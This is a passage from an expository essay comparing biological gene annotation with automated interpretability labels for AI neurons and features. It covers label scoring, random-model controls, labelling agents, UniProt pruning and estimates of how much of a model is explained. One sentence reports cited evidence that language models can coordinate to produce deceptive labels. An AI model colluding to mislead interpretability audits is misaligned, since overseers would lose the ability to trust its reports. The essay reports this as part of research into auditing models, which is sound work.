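| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a label hardly affects its detection score, but drawing new passages from the same collection can change the ranking of features almost completely. The ten features that scored highest on one draw had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another. Overlap is a somewhat strict measure, since it is also low when all the features are about equally good. Average detection scores were much steadier, and for Pythia-160M they stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An auditor can therefore use the scores to roughly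 judge a whole set of labels, but not to pick out the trustworthy ones after a single run.

The choice of passages and the design of the test probably contribute more to these errors than weak judges do. *C²R* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people's and found that they matched 97.3% of the time, so a language model may apply a label much as a person would.

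### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the pipeline on models that should have had nothing to explain. They replaced the weights of open models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights each, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the random models' activity, labelled the features and scored the labels by fuzzing.

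The random and trained versions of the largest model got similar scores. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones.

The labels for a random model may well be accurate. A language model starts by turning each token into a list of numbers, normally the same list every time the token appears. Random weights scramble these lists the same way each time, so some pattern of activity will still appear whenever the text contains "Tuesday". An autoencoder can find that pattern, and "the word Tuesday" will then be a correct label for it. Heap and colleagues tested this by giving a model new random numbers each time a token appeared, and scores dropped to near chance.

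Fuzzing tests whether a label predicts when a feature fires, but not whether the model learned the feature in training or uses it for anything. ENCODE's broadest maps had the same weakness.

Heap and colleagues also found a measurement that does tell the two kinds of model apart. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token *i*, the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

is zero for a feature that fires on only one token, and higher for a feature that fires on many. In trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where we would expect more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, only that the usual average scores can fail to show it.

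*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, with a real model but an autoencoder left partly random instead of fully trained. Its features still got sensible labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. The paper also reports a test on artificial data with known features, where three of the four leading autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, even though these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

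These controls and the false explanations of random networks that Méloux and colleagues collected are good reasons not to treat a high average score as evidence of understanding. They are weaker evidence about any particular label. A random model couldn't easily produce the evidence a researcher gets by switching a feature off and seeing the predicted change.

### Agents that test their own labels

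Several groups have tried to improve labels by letting the labeller run experiments, with mixed results. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that begins with one or more possible labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should make the feature fire and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises it, usually up to four times.

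A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of 1,600 features when the agent used GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the improvement, because the original was often ranked against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come top 80% of the time.

Individual cases are more convincing. The original label for one feature described expressions of knowledge in technical troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responds to informal French. For another feature, several unrelated labels did about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning instead of choosing one label.

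*Multi-shot AutoInterp* tested a similar agent on features that are hard to explain, and the agent's labels predicted the features' activity with 7.7% greater accuracy than existing methods. One feature that had looked meaningless to the researchers turned out to fire on parallel ideas. Parkhamchuk and Payne may have seen no average gain partly because experiments can't add much when a simple label already scores well. For the other features, better descriptions did little to raise the scores in their tests.

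Running more experiments also didn't help on a harder task, explaining the parts of whole circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls for each part, but its explanations matched the published ones no better than those of a model that saw a fixed set of results and answered once.

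Some of the published explanations were doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly contradicted the published description would lose marks.

### Whether label errors spread between models

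Errors spread through protein databases because software copied annotations from one entry to the next. Labellers of AI models usually start afresh with each model, using that model's own activity. They mostly have to do this for autoencoder features, because even autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, as van der Ben and colleagues point out. Feature 4,000 in one has no particular connection to feature 4,000 in another. Long chains of copied labels are therefore unlikely, but errors could spread in four other ways.

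| Route | Does it happen? | Evidence that it spreads errors |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller's bias affects everything it labels | Documented | Some, from small samples |
| Labellers learn from earlier labels | Documented | None found |
| Researchers and agents reuse public labels | Documented | One expert's misjudgements |
| Labels pass from a base model to its finetuned version | Only possible | None found |

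A shared bias is the best supported of these. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so they tend to miss spelling patterns, as with the feature for tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne also estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are mainly about output, and say that all current automated methods label these wrongly. A second labeller helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two labellers each mislabel 20% of features and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same feature only 4% of the time. If they fail on the same features, that figure will be 20%, and their agreement will be misleading.

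Kim and colleagues used agreement between three labellers as a sign of reliability, but warned that it may reflect shared biases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used Qwen and Mistral models, which come from different developers, to write labels and test each other's. This is a sensible safeguard against models favouring their own wording, but not against blind spots they share. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels, a risk that did not arise with protein databases.

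A bias shared by automated labels doesn't grow with each copy, as errors in a protein database can. Once someone builds a better labeller, they can discard the old labels and label the model's parts again.

Training a labeller on earlier labels is closer to copying. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Choi and colleagues, who generated several labels for each neuron and finetuned a small Llama model (trained it further) on the highest-scoring ones. The new labeller was much cheaper to run. It probably also learned any bias in the scoring, such as one towards short, simple labels, but nobody seems to have measured this.

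An automated labeller can also repeat old labels by accident, because language models learn from published papers. Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised the published answer to at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial clues. A labeller could therefore repeat a published mistake and appear to have reached it independently. For the doubtful attention head, though, the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the published pattern.

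Researchers already routinely reuse public labels. Kim and colleagues took two of their three sets of labels from Neuronpedia, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can start from labels from other projects. An existing label can mislead even a careful reader. One of Kim and colleagues' three experts read the labels before the passages. For one feature, this expert read "missing", searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as faulty. On a closer look, the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed three verdicts of this kind, while the two who read the passages first didn't have the problem.

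The same study comes closest to measuring annotation transfer, although its classifier copied the experts' verdicts on labels, not the labels themselves, to other features with similar statistics. Kim and colleagues scored the verdicts from 0 to 1, giving rare categories as much weight as common ones. The experts' own verdicts scored 0.60–0.65 and the copied ones 0.23–0.29. The test set contained many ambiguous features, so the copied verdicts probably did better on other features.

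Passing labels from a base model to its finetuned versions would be real annotation transfer. Developers often produce many finetuned versions of one base model, and each neuron keeps its position in all of them, so the old labels would be easy to reuse. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a related practice in which some researchers train one model to answer questions about a second model's activity, then also use it on finetuned versions of the second model. Barez does not report how many errors carry over.

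Most neurons may keep the same function after light finetuning, just as Piezo1 has the same function in mice and humans. But an auditor often wants to know what finetuning changed, and the neurons that changed are the ones whose old labels are most likely to be wrong. Rerunning the detection test on the finetuned model would catch some of these errors, but it would miss a neuron that fires on the same text as before and now has a different effect.

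## How much of the genome's function is still unknown

Besides the genes and proteins with wrong annotations, many have no informative annotation at all. The share depends on what researchers count and what they accept as knowing a function. About 16% of human genes lack any reviewed annotation, while more than 99.8% of the proteins in UniProt have functions that nobody has tested. The UniProt figure supports the third premise, that a large part of a system stays unexplained for decades, more easily than the human gene figure does.

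Both figures cover only proteins and the genes that code for them. The ENCODE dispute was mostly about the rest of the genome.

### Two hundred million proteins

UniProt (2026) held 203,130,941 entries in its January release. Curators had reviewed 574,627 of them, or 0.28%, and the rest had only automated annotations.

A reviewed entry may describe a protein that no one has tested, because a curator can conclude from the evidence that it probably does the same thing as a related protein. In the November release, 83% of reviewed entries included a statement of function (UniProt, 2026). But the reviewed entries cover a dozen strains of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, with more than 450 proteins from each, and laboratories almost certainly haven't repeated every experiment in every strain.

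The same statistics list 21.2% of reviewed entries as having "evidence at protein level" and 66.9% as "inferred from homology", meaning inferred from a related protein. These categories describe the evidence that the protein exists, not its function, because a laboratory can detect a protein in a cell without learning anything about what it does.

A better count includes only proteins whose statement of function cites an experiment. In March 2022, a search of UniProt's reference organisms found about 72,000 such proteins out of more than 64 million, or 0.11%. If nearly all of the 72,000 were reviewed entries, about one in eight reviewed entries had direct experimental support for the stated function.

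Review is also slow. The number of reviewed entries grew by 1,446 between the January and November releases. At that rate, curators would need more than 100,000 years to review the unreviewed entries.

### How deleting entries raised the explained share

UniProt has since become much smaller on purpose. *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) explains that cheap sequencing had led to a large influx of proteins. UniProt planned to keep the reviewed entries, one or a few representative sets of proteins for each species, and any other entry with important evidence, such as an experimental annotation or a known structure. It expected to cover 34% more species with up to 43% fewer proteins.

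*UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that UniProt moved 125.9 million entries to its archive during 2025. As of January 2026, it had marked another 58.8 million for removal and planned to keep 141.1 million. By August the removal was under way, and 593 of the 686 marked proteins in one family were gone.

Every reviewed entry stays, so the reviewed share changes as follows:

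574,627 ÷ 203,130,941 = 0.28%

574,627 ÷ 141,148,902 = 0.41%

The share rises by almost half, and the curators' backlog shrinks from more than 100,000 years to about 75,000, although nobody has learned anything new about any protein. If UniProt had also kept the entries it archived in 2025, the share would have been 0.18%.

There are good reasons to prefer the smaller total. For example, more than 63,000 UniProt entries matched a single HIV protein, Gag, and UniProt marked over 99% of them for removal. An experiment on one version of Gag tells biologists a lot about the others, so counting each version as a separate unexplained protein overstates how much they don't know.

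But some of the removed proteins are among the least understood. UniProt is keeping 62.5% of its entries for eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but only 22.6% of those for archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder found that many archaeal groups known mainly from DNA in the environment lose nearly all their entries. The proteins in UniProt therefore look better understood partly because it has removed some that are poorly understood.

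A rise in the share of parts explained is weak evidence of progress unless the list of parts stays the same. The choice of unit, such as proteins or protein families, matters even more. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (2025) reports experimental annotations for 11,952 protein families in a classification that covers 144 organisms. *The Unknome project*, a database from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, counts 15,589 families in the same classification. The two projects may use slightly different versions, but roughly three-quarters of these families seem to have at least one tested member, whereas the tested share of individual proteins was about 0.1%.

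Neither count includes most of the proteins found by metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or gut contents without growing the organisms. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder cite an analysis of 26,931 environmental datasets that found 1.17 billion protein sequences with no detectable similarity to 102,491 reference genomes or to Pfam, a catalogue of protein families. That is almost six times as many sequences as UniProt held in January. Some are probably fragments or mistakes, since the analysis included sequences as short as 36 amino acids. But grouping similar sequences produced 106,198 new clusters with more than 100 members each, which are hard to dismiss entirely as noise.

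### A cell with almost no spare genes

The bacterium JCVI-syn3.0 is the closest thing to a controlled test of how much biologists know. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) built a synthetic version of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome with 901 genes. They inserted DNA at random to find out which genes the cell could lose, then used the results to design smaller genomes. The smallest that worked had 473 genes. According to JCVI's *First Minimal Synthetic Bacterial Cell*, the functions of 149 of these genes, or 32%, were unknown in 2016.

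These researchers had written the whole genome themselves and knew that the cell needed nearly every gene in it, but they still couldn't say what the products of about a third of the genes did. Elizabeth Strychalski, who studies the cell, told JCVI that the capacity to build and modify genomes had "rapidly outpaced our ability to predict phenotype from genotype", that is, to predict an organism's traits from its DNA. Strychalski and colleagues later identified seven genes that the cell needs to divide normally, five of which had no known role before that work.

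The number of unknown genes has fallen since 2016, but the published counts use different definitions. Of the 149 genes originally counted as unknown, 84 had a generic description, such as the type of reaction an enzyme carries out, and about 65 were complete unknowns (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides …*). By April 2021, the total had fallen to between 85 and 100, according to BioWorld's *Seven mostly unknown genes bring order to minimal genome cell division*.

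Mushegian and colleagues studied 56 proteins that still had no informative annotation after an earlier round of predictions. They searched for distant relatives, using both the sequences and computer-predicted shapes, and found clues to 16 of them. That leaves about 40, or 9% of the cell's 438 proteins. This count leaves out proteins with only a generic description, so the fair comparison is with the 65 complete unknowns, not with all 149 unknowns.

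The 16 new annotations are also predictions that nobody has tested, and some raise new questions. One essential gene codes for a protein that resembles a bacterial toxin, but all four amino acids that the toxin needs for its reaction have changed. The protein probably can't carry out that reaction, so the resemblance doesn't explain why the cell needs it. Another gene classed as essential also codes for a toxin-like protein, but inserting DNA into it may disturb neighbouring genes, so the cell may need those genes rather than the protein.

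### *E. coli* and yeast

*E. coli* has been a standard laboratory organism for generations, but many of its genes still have no experimental evidence of function. *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes …* (Ghatak, King et al., 2019) combined four databases and found none for 1,600 of 4,623 genes. Only 111 of those 1,600 had no evidence of any kind. For most of the others, biologists had at least a clue, such as a similar gene in another species.

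*The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* uses a narrower definition, in which a gene is unknown only if it lacks both direct experimental evidence and a convincing resemblance to a characterised protein. *E. coli* would have fewer than 1,600 unknown genes by this definition. Even so, unknowns make up 40–60% of the genes in genomes and metagenomes, and between 20% and 86% in different cultured bacteria. Laboratories have concentrated on a few species, and larger genomes tend to have a higher share of unknown genes.

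Baker's yeast and fission yeast are as thoroughly studied as any organisms with a cell nucleus. About 20% of their proteins have no known role in a biological process, and that share barely changed in the decade to 2022.

### Human genes

About two-thirds of human genes have at least one annotation based on an experiment with the human gene itself. Feuermann, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, extended this coverage by using experiments on related genes. They worked through 6,333 gene families in three steps:

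1. Place the related genes from many species on a family tree and mark every experimental annotation.
2. Decide on which branch each function probably arose, and whether any later branch lost it.
3. Give each human gene the functions it should have inherited.

One of these families contains ten human genes for enzymes that activate the small proteins that cells attach to other proteins as tags. The evidence for one function of the human gene ATG7 comes from experiments in mice and baker's yeast. The tree shows that a related gene, UBA7, lost the ability to activate one tag, ubiquitin, and gained the ability to activate another, ISG15. Software that simply copied the annotation of a similar gene could easily have missed that change.

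The method covered 17,079 of 20,851 human genes, or 82%. Feuermann and colleagues estimated that 90–97% of the annotations it added were reliable. A second version raised coverage to 84%, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

A gene needs only one annotation to count as covered. The Gene Ontology records molecular functions, biological processes and where in the cell a protein works, so a gene can count when biologists know little more than its protein's location. In the first version, 58% of human genes were annotated with a molecular function and 67% with a biological process. Even in the second version, only 47% have all three kinds of annotation.

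Sandwalk gives a much lower figure for direct annotation, about a third of human proteins. That figure appears to come from confusing genes with annotations. Feuermann and colleagues found direct experimental support for 38% of their 68,667 annotations. But each covered gene has about four annotations, and some genes have direct support for one and not the others. Sandwalk's figure implies that 13,000 human genes lack any direct annotation, but the number is nearly 7,000. At $450,000 per gene, a first look at all of them would cost about $3 billion, half of what it would cost for 13,000.

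| What researchers counted | What counts as explained | Share unexplained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt entries, January 2026 | A curator has reviewed the entry | 99.7% | UniProt |
| Genes in cultured bacteria | Direct experiment or a convincing match to a characterised protein | 20–86% | *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* |
| *E. coli* genes | Experimental evidence of function | 35% | Ghatak and colleagues |
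| Genes of the minimal cell, 2016 | A specific function | 32% | JCVI |
| Human genes | All three kinds of annotation | 53% | *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* |
| Human genes | An experiment on the human gene | 33% | Feuermann and colleagues |
| Human genes | Any reviewed annotation, including from relatives | 16% | *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* |

The last three rows describe the same genome at nearly the same time. Even the strictest requires only one annotation of each kind, a much lower standard than predicting what a new mutation will do.

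### Why some genes stay unexplained

Biologists mostly study genes that other biologists have already studied. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, measured this by dividing each paper among the genes it mentions:

score of a gene = Σ (mentions of that gene ÷ mentions of all genes)

A gene's score is its share of the gene mentions in each paper, added up over all papers. For example, a paper that mentions one gene 30 times and other genes 70 times adds 0.3 to the first gene's score. A score of 10 is therefore equivalent to ten papers that mention only that gene.

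Of the 4,273 *E. coli* genes in the study, 342 had scores of 100 or more and accounted for 65% of the literature. Another 2,366 genes, more than half, scored below 10 and accounted for less than 4%. Some of the attention has little to do with function. For example, the gene with the highest score codes for an enzyme that laboratories use as a standard tool.

Cheap sequencing didn't correct the imbalance. Until about 2009, a growing number of neglected genes received their first papers each year. The number then fell, while research on well-studied genes grew much faster than before. Tantoso and colleagues think research teams avoid the risk of starting on an unknown gene. A gene typically took about 20 papers over 15 years to reach a score of 10, after which research on it became safer. The genes that nobody had mentioned may also have been the hardest to study, but many barely studied genes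 remained when interest in them declined.

Tantoso and colleagues describe an earlier count in which about 4,800 human genes accounted for almost 95% of the literature and about 4,000 had no papers. Discoveries of new gene functions peaked at about 550 in 2000, as the draft human genome neared publication, and then fell sharply.

More money and different incentives could fix neglect, but they would help less with genes that matter only in unusual conditions. Ghatak and colleagues found that the unexplained *E. coli* genes tend to be less active than others. Tantoso and colleagues checked which genes tend to occur in the same strains as two completely uncharacterised genes, *yahV* and *yddL*. The results linked the two genes to movement or to coping with osmotic stress, such as a sudden change in salt concentration. If that is right, researchers who delete one of them and grow the bacteria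 in a broth where they need neither ability may see no effect. Work on the minimal cell has the same limitation, because which genes the cell needs depends on what its growth medium supplies.

Other proteins have no studied relative from which to make a first guess at their function. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's figures imply that about 18% of the proteins in UniProt in January 2026 matched nothing in InterPro, which combines several catalogues of protein families and their parts. In the minimal cell, 61% of the 56 unexplained proteins had no recognisable part, compared with 11% of all its proteins. One of the 56 has a predicted shape like a cupped palm, and Mushegian and colleagues found nothing similar in any public database.

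Such proteins may still be important. Sean Munro, a cell biologist who helped create the Unknome database, told The Scientist about proteins that are "very well conserved in evolution, but absolutely nothing is known about them" (*Stepping Into the Unknome*). Their conservation suggests that they do something useful.

### How fast the unknown share is shrinking

The Unknome database gives each protein family a "knownness" score. It adds up the Gene Ontology terms for each member of the family, giving more weight to stronger evidence, and uses the highest total:

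knownness = max over members (Σ weight of each term)

If a fly protein has two terms with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.5, and its human relative has none, the family scores 2.5. The score leaves out terms for where a protein is found in the cell, which reveal little about what it does.

Among families that include human proteins, the share scoring 2 or less fell from 43% to 23% in ten years, according to MForum's *Investigating the “unknome”*, a report on the database's 2023 paper. The halving time was therefore

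10 ÷ log₂(43 ÷ 23) ≈ 11 years

The cost of sequencing a genome fell about nine times as fast, halving every 1.2 years on average.

This is real progress, but a score above 2 requires little knowledge. A family can score that high because of one well-studied member, and scores also rise when curators add findings from old papers. The yeast figures, which are based on whether a protein has a known role in a biological process, hardly changed over a similar period. Biologists seem to learn something about a protein much faster than they learn what it contributes to the cell.

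Recent gains in experimental evidence have been modest too. The number of experimental annotations in the Gene Ontology, across all species, grew 14%, from about 997,000 in November 2022 to 1,135,000 in July 2025. Curators drew the new annotations from roughly 15,000 papers.

Tantoso and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a full list of *E. coli* gene functions was 25 to 30 years away, if the number of papers on neglected genes didn't fall any further. The *E. coli* genome has been available since 1997, so even if they are right, the list will have taken more than half a century.

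## How much of a model has been explained

In autumn 2026, estimates of how much of an AI model researchers have explained ranged from under 0.01% to about 90%. The high figure is Cammarata's, for the share of neurons in one open model that have a single main job. The low figure, for the share of the best models' inner workings that is understood, comes from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *Media Monitor* (2026) reported it in a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about Cammarata's essay.

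Both could be right, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron in a model and still be unable to explain most of what the model does. Cammarata's figure also isn't quite the share of neurons that anyone has explained.

### What the 90% counts

Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the sign sets the direction of its effect, so Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles" with separate functions. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles, so 2–4% would be between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

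Counting poles gives a higher percentage than counting neurons, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one at each pole, counts as two simple poles. This is defensible, since the neuron can't be at both poles at once. But fewer than 90% of neurons would count as simple if each had to have a single label.

The figure also depends on how weak a firing the researcher counts. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another fires on Donald Trump, and weakly on MAGA hats and people around him. The first neuron has one job if "the Titanic and things like it" counts as one, but a stricter reader could count three.

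Researchers also have to decide what counts as a "strong" activation. If a neuron's highest activation is 20, one rule might keep the top 1% of its activations, and another might keep every activation above 10. If the neuron rarely goes above 10, the first rule includes many more passages, and probably more apparent functions. Cammarata prefers to use each neuron's own range rather than one standard for all neurons.

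Errors can go the other way too. A labelling tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". About 97% of poles in the sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but these samples were small. Cammarata calls any single score a "broad pointer" and says the essay includes one partly because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

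The 90% is an estimate, based on preliminary audits, of the share of poles that have a main job. It is not the share whose job someone has identified and checked. The genomic equivalent would be an estimate that 90% of genes have a function biologists could state in a sentence, which could be true even if they knew the function of only a few.

Existing labels cover much less. Neuronpedia, a public website for features and their labels, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in November 2026 that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation were for a different neuron, 15% of the neurons would have a label, and some of those labels would be wrong.

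### From 1.7% to 90% in three years

Cammarata's 2023 OpenAI project explained 1.7% of the model's neurons by its most generous measure, and about 0.3% by a stricter one that required a simulation score of at least 0.8. That year, a rater for Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

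At least three changes contributed to the increase to 90%. Labelling tools improved. The models were different, and GPT-2's neurons lack the gate that most newer models have. The test also changed, from whether a label predicts a neuron's activations to whether the neuron has one main function. Someone would have to apply both tests to both models to tell how much each change contributed. The two figures therefore don't show a 50-fold gain in understanding. UniProt's reviewed share similarly rose by almost half when it deleted entries, although nobody had learned anything new about a protein.

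Cammarata's stronger argument is that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

The most famous circuit thought to show superposition comes from the same model. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read, but no later neuron reads that combination. They showed no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

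Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look mixed developed through recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new functions alongside its old ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched this development might miss the connection and call the neuron polysemantic.

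That history explains why the neuron has several functions, but an auditor still has to know about all of them. Similarly, the annotation for a duck enzyme that also bends light in the eye has to list both functions, even though evolution explains how the enzyme came to have them.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

In November, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They named three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of analysis. Single neurons might have no identifiable role, each might respond to inputs that no short description could cover, or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron fires.

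Researchers found that neurons exert most of their influence when they fire strongly, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and used these connections to group its firings into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some neurons were truly polysemantic, but they had only a few modes.

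For the third, they tested written descriptions with the judge test and the simulation, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They also had a model write text from the description alone, and that text made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

That is an impressive result. A wrong description would be very unlikely to pass, but an incomplete one could. A description that mentioned only Colorado could still produce a record activation in the neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. All three tests favour a neuron's main job and its strong firings, which are also what Tigges and colleagues found the model depends on most. The scores are good evidence that neurons have main jobs that a short description can capture, but they don't measure how many neurons have complete descriptions.

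### Anthropic's study of what neurons add

Shone and Dunlap tested the three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, a concept may look different from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

Researchers examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still have unrelated triggers. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel.

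The 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2–4% of poles. A neuron would pass this test every time even if it did one job in some passages and an unrelated job, with the opposite sign, in others.

The result also depends on the J-lens, the tool used to read a neuron's output. A neuron in an early layer adds a list of numbers that later layers will transform, so comparing that list directly with the vocabulary can be misleading. The J-lens instead uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in one list changes when each number in an earlier list changes slightly. It averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed conversion from a layer's numbers to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, and built a version that mostly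 discards them. A noisy reading could hide a second concept or make one appear where there is none, so the count would be worth repeating with the newer lens.

Shone and Dunlap tested the second objection by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Labels for neurons in different layers can therefore use the same vocabulary, which makes it much easier to follow a computation through the model.

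The third objection was half right. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. Facts can therefore be read from the neurons, though a complete list of neuron labels might have no entry for any particular fact. To explain how the model recalls a fact, a researcher has to find the relevant neurons and work out how they combine.

### The objections

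Chris Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford University, told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture. Hilton also objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the news was limited and not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

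Potts's objection that the essay was a hunch was fair in October, when it was presented as a working hypothesis. It has been less fair since Goodfire and Anthropic published their measurements in November. His second objection has held up better, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't tell anyone what thousands of them will do together.

Potts had already argued for something close to Cammarata's view of neurons. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), Potts's annotated lyrics for a song mocking rival interpretability methods, points out that the gates in modern language models make their layers resemble sparse autoencoders, which reduces the need to train a separate one. Potts also notes that an autoencoder's features aren't uniquely determined, even when it rebuilds the model's activity perfectly. One concept might appear as a single feature or be split across several.

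If a second autoencoder can divide the same activity into a different set of features, the total number of features isn't fixed, which is a serious problem for any estimate of the share explained. The number of neurons, at least, is fixed, as is the number of genes in the minimal cell.

Nanda's verdict fits the Google DeepMind team's shift to problems it can solve directly. Nanda and colleagues planned to use empirical feedback on those problems to judge their progress. By that standard, the discovery that neurons have clearly defined functions matters only if it helps someone solve such a problem.

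Neurons are also only part of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 70% of the weights define neurons and about 17% belong to attention heads. Most of the rest convert tokens to numbers and back. A count of neurons leaves out the attention heads and the shared list *x* that every layer reads and updates.

Superposition may occur in that list rather than in the neurons. Linsefors (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects compression in *x* but not in the neurons of a typical well-trained model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that all add to the same list of 4,096 entries, so space is much more limited in the list than among the neurons.

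A list of length *d* has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The cost is interference. If *m* other concepts are active at equal strength along random directions, then reading one concept from the list gives a typical error, relative to its strength, of about

√(*m*/*d*)

With *d* = 4,096, the error is about 0.1 when 41 other concepts are active and 0.5 when 1,000 are. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much of this noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another reason to doubt that superposition is everywhere is that a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components than there are neurons.

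Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough either. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described neurons as already fairly sparse and tractable but predicted that researchers would need other tools for attention and the shared list.

### From parts to behaviour

An auditor usually wants an explanation of something the model did, and researchers can explain much less than 90% of a model's behaviour. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using learned features in place of neurons. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and kept them short, so the share for ordinary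 use could be quite different.

Arora and colleagues repeated one of those case studies using neurons. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

They measured circuits more precisely on a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete". They used 300 pairs of phrases to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Let *m* be the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. The two measures are

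faithfulness = (*m*(circuit only) − *m*(neither)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(neither))

completeness = (*m*(everything else) − *m*(neither)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(neither))

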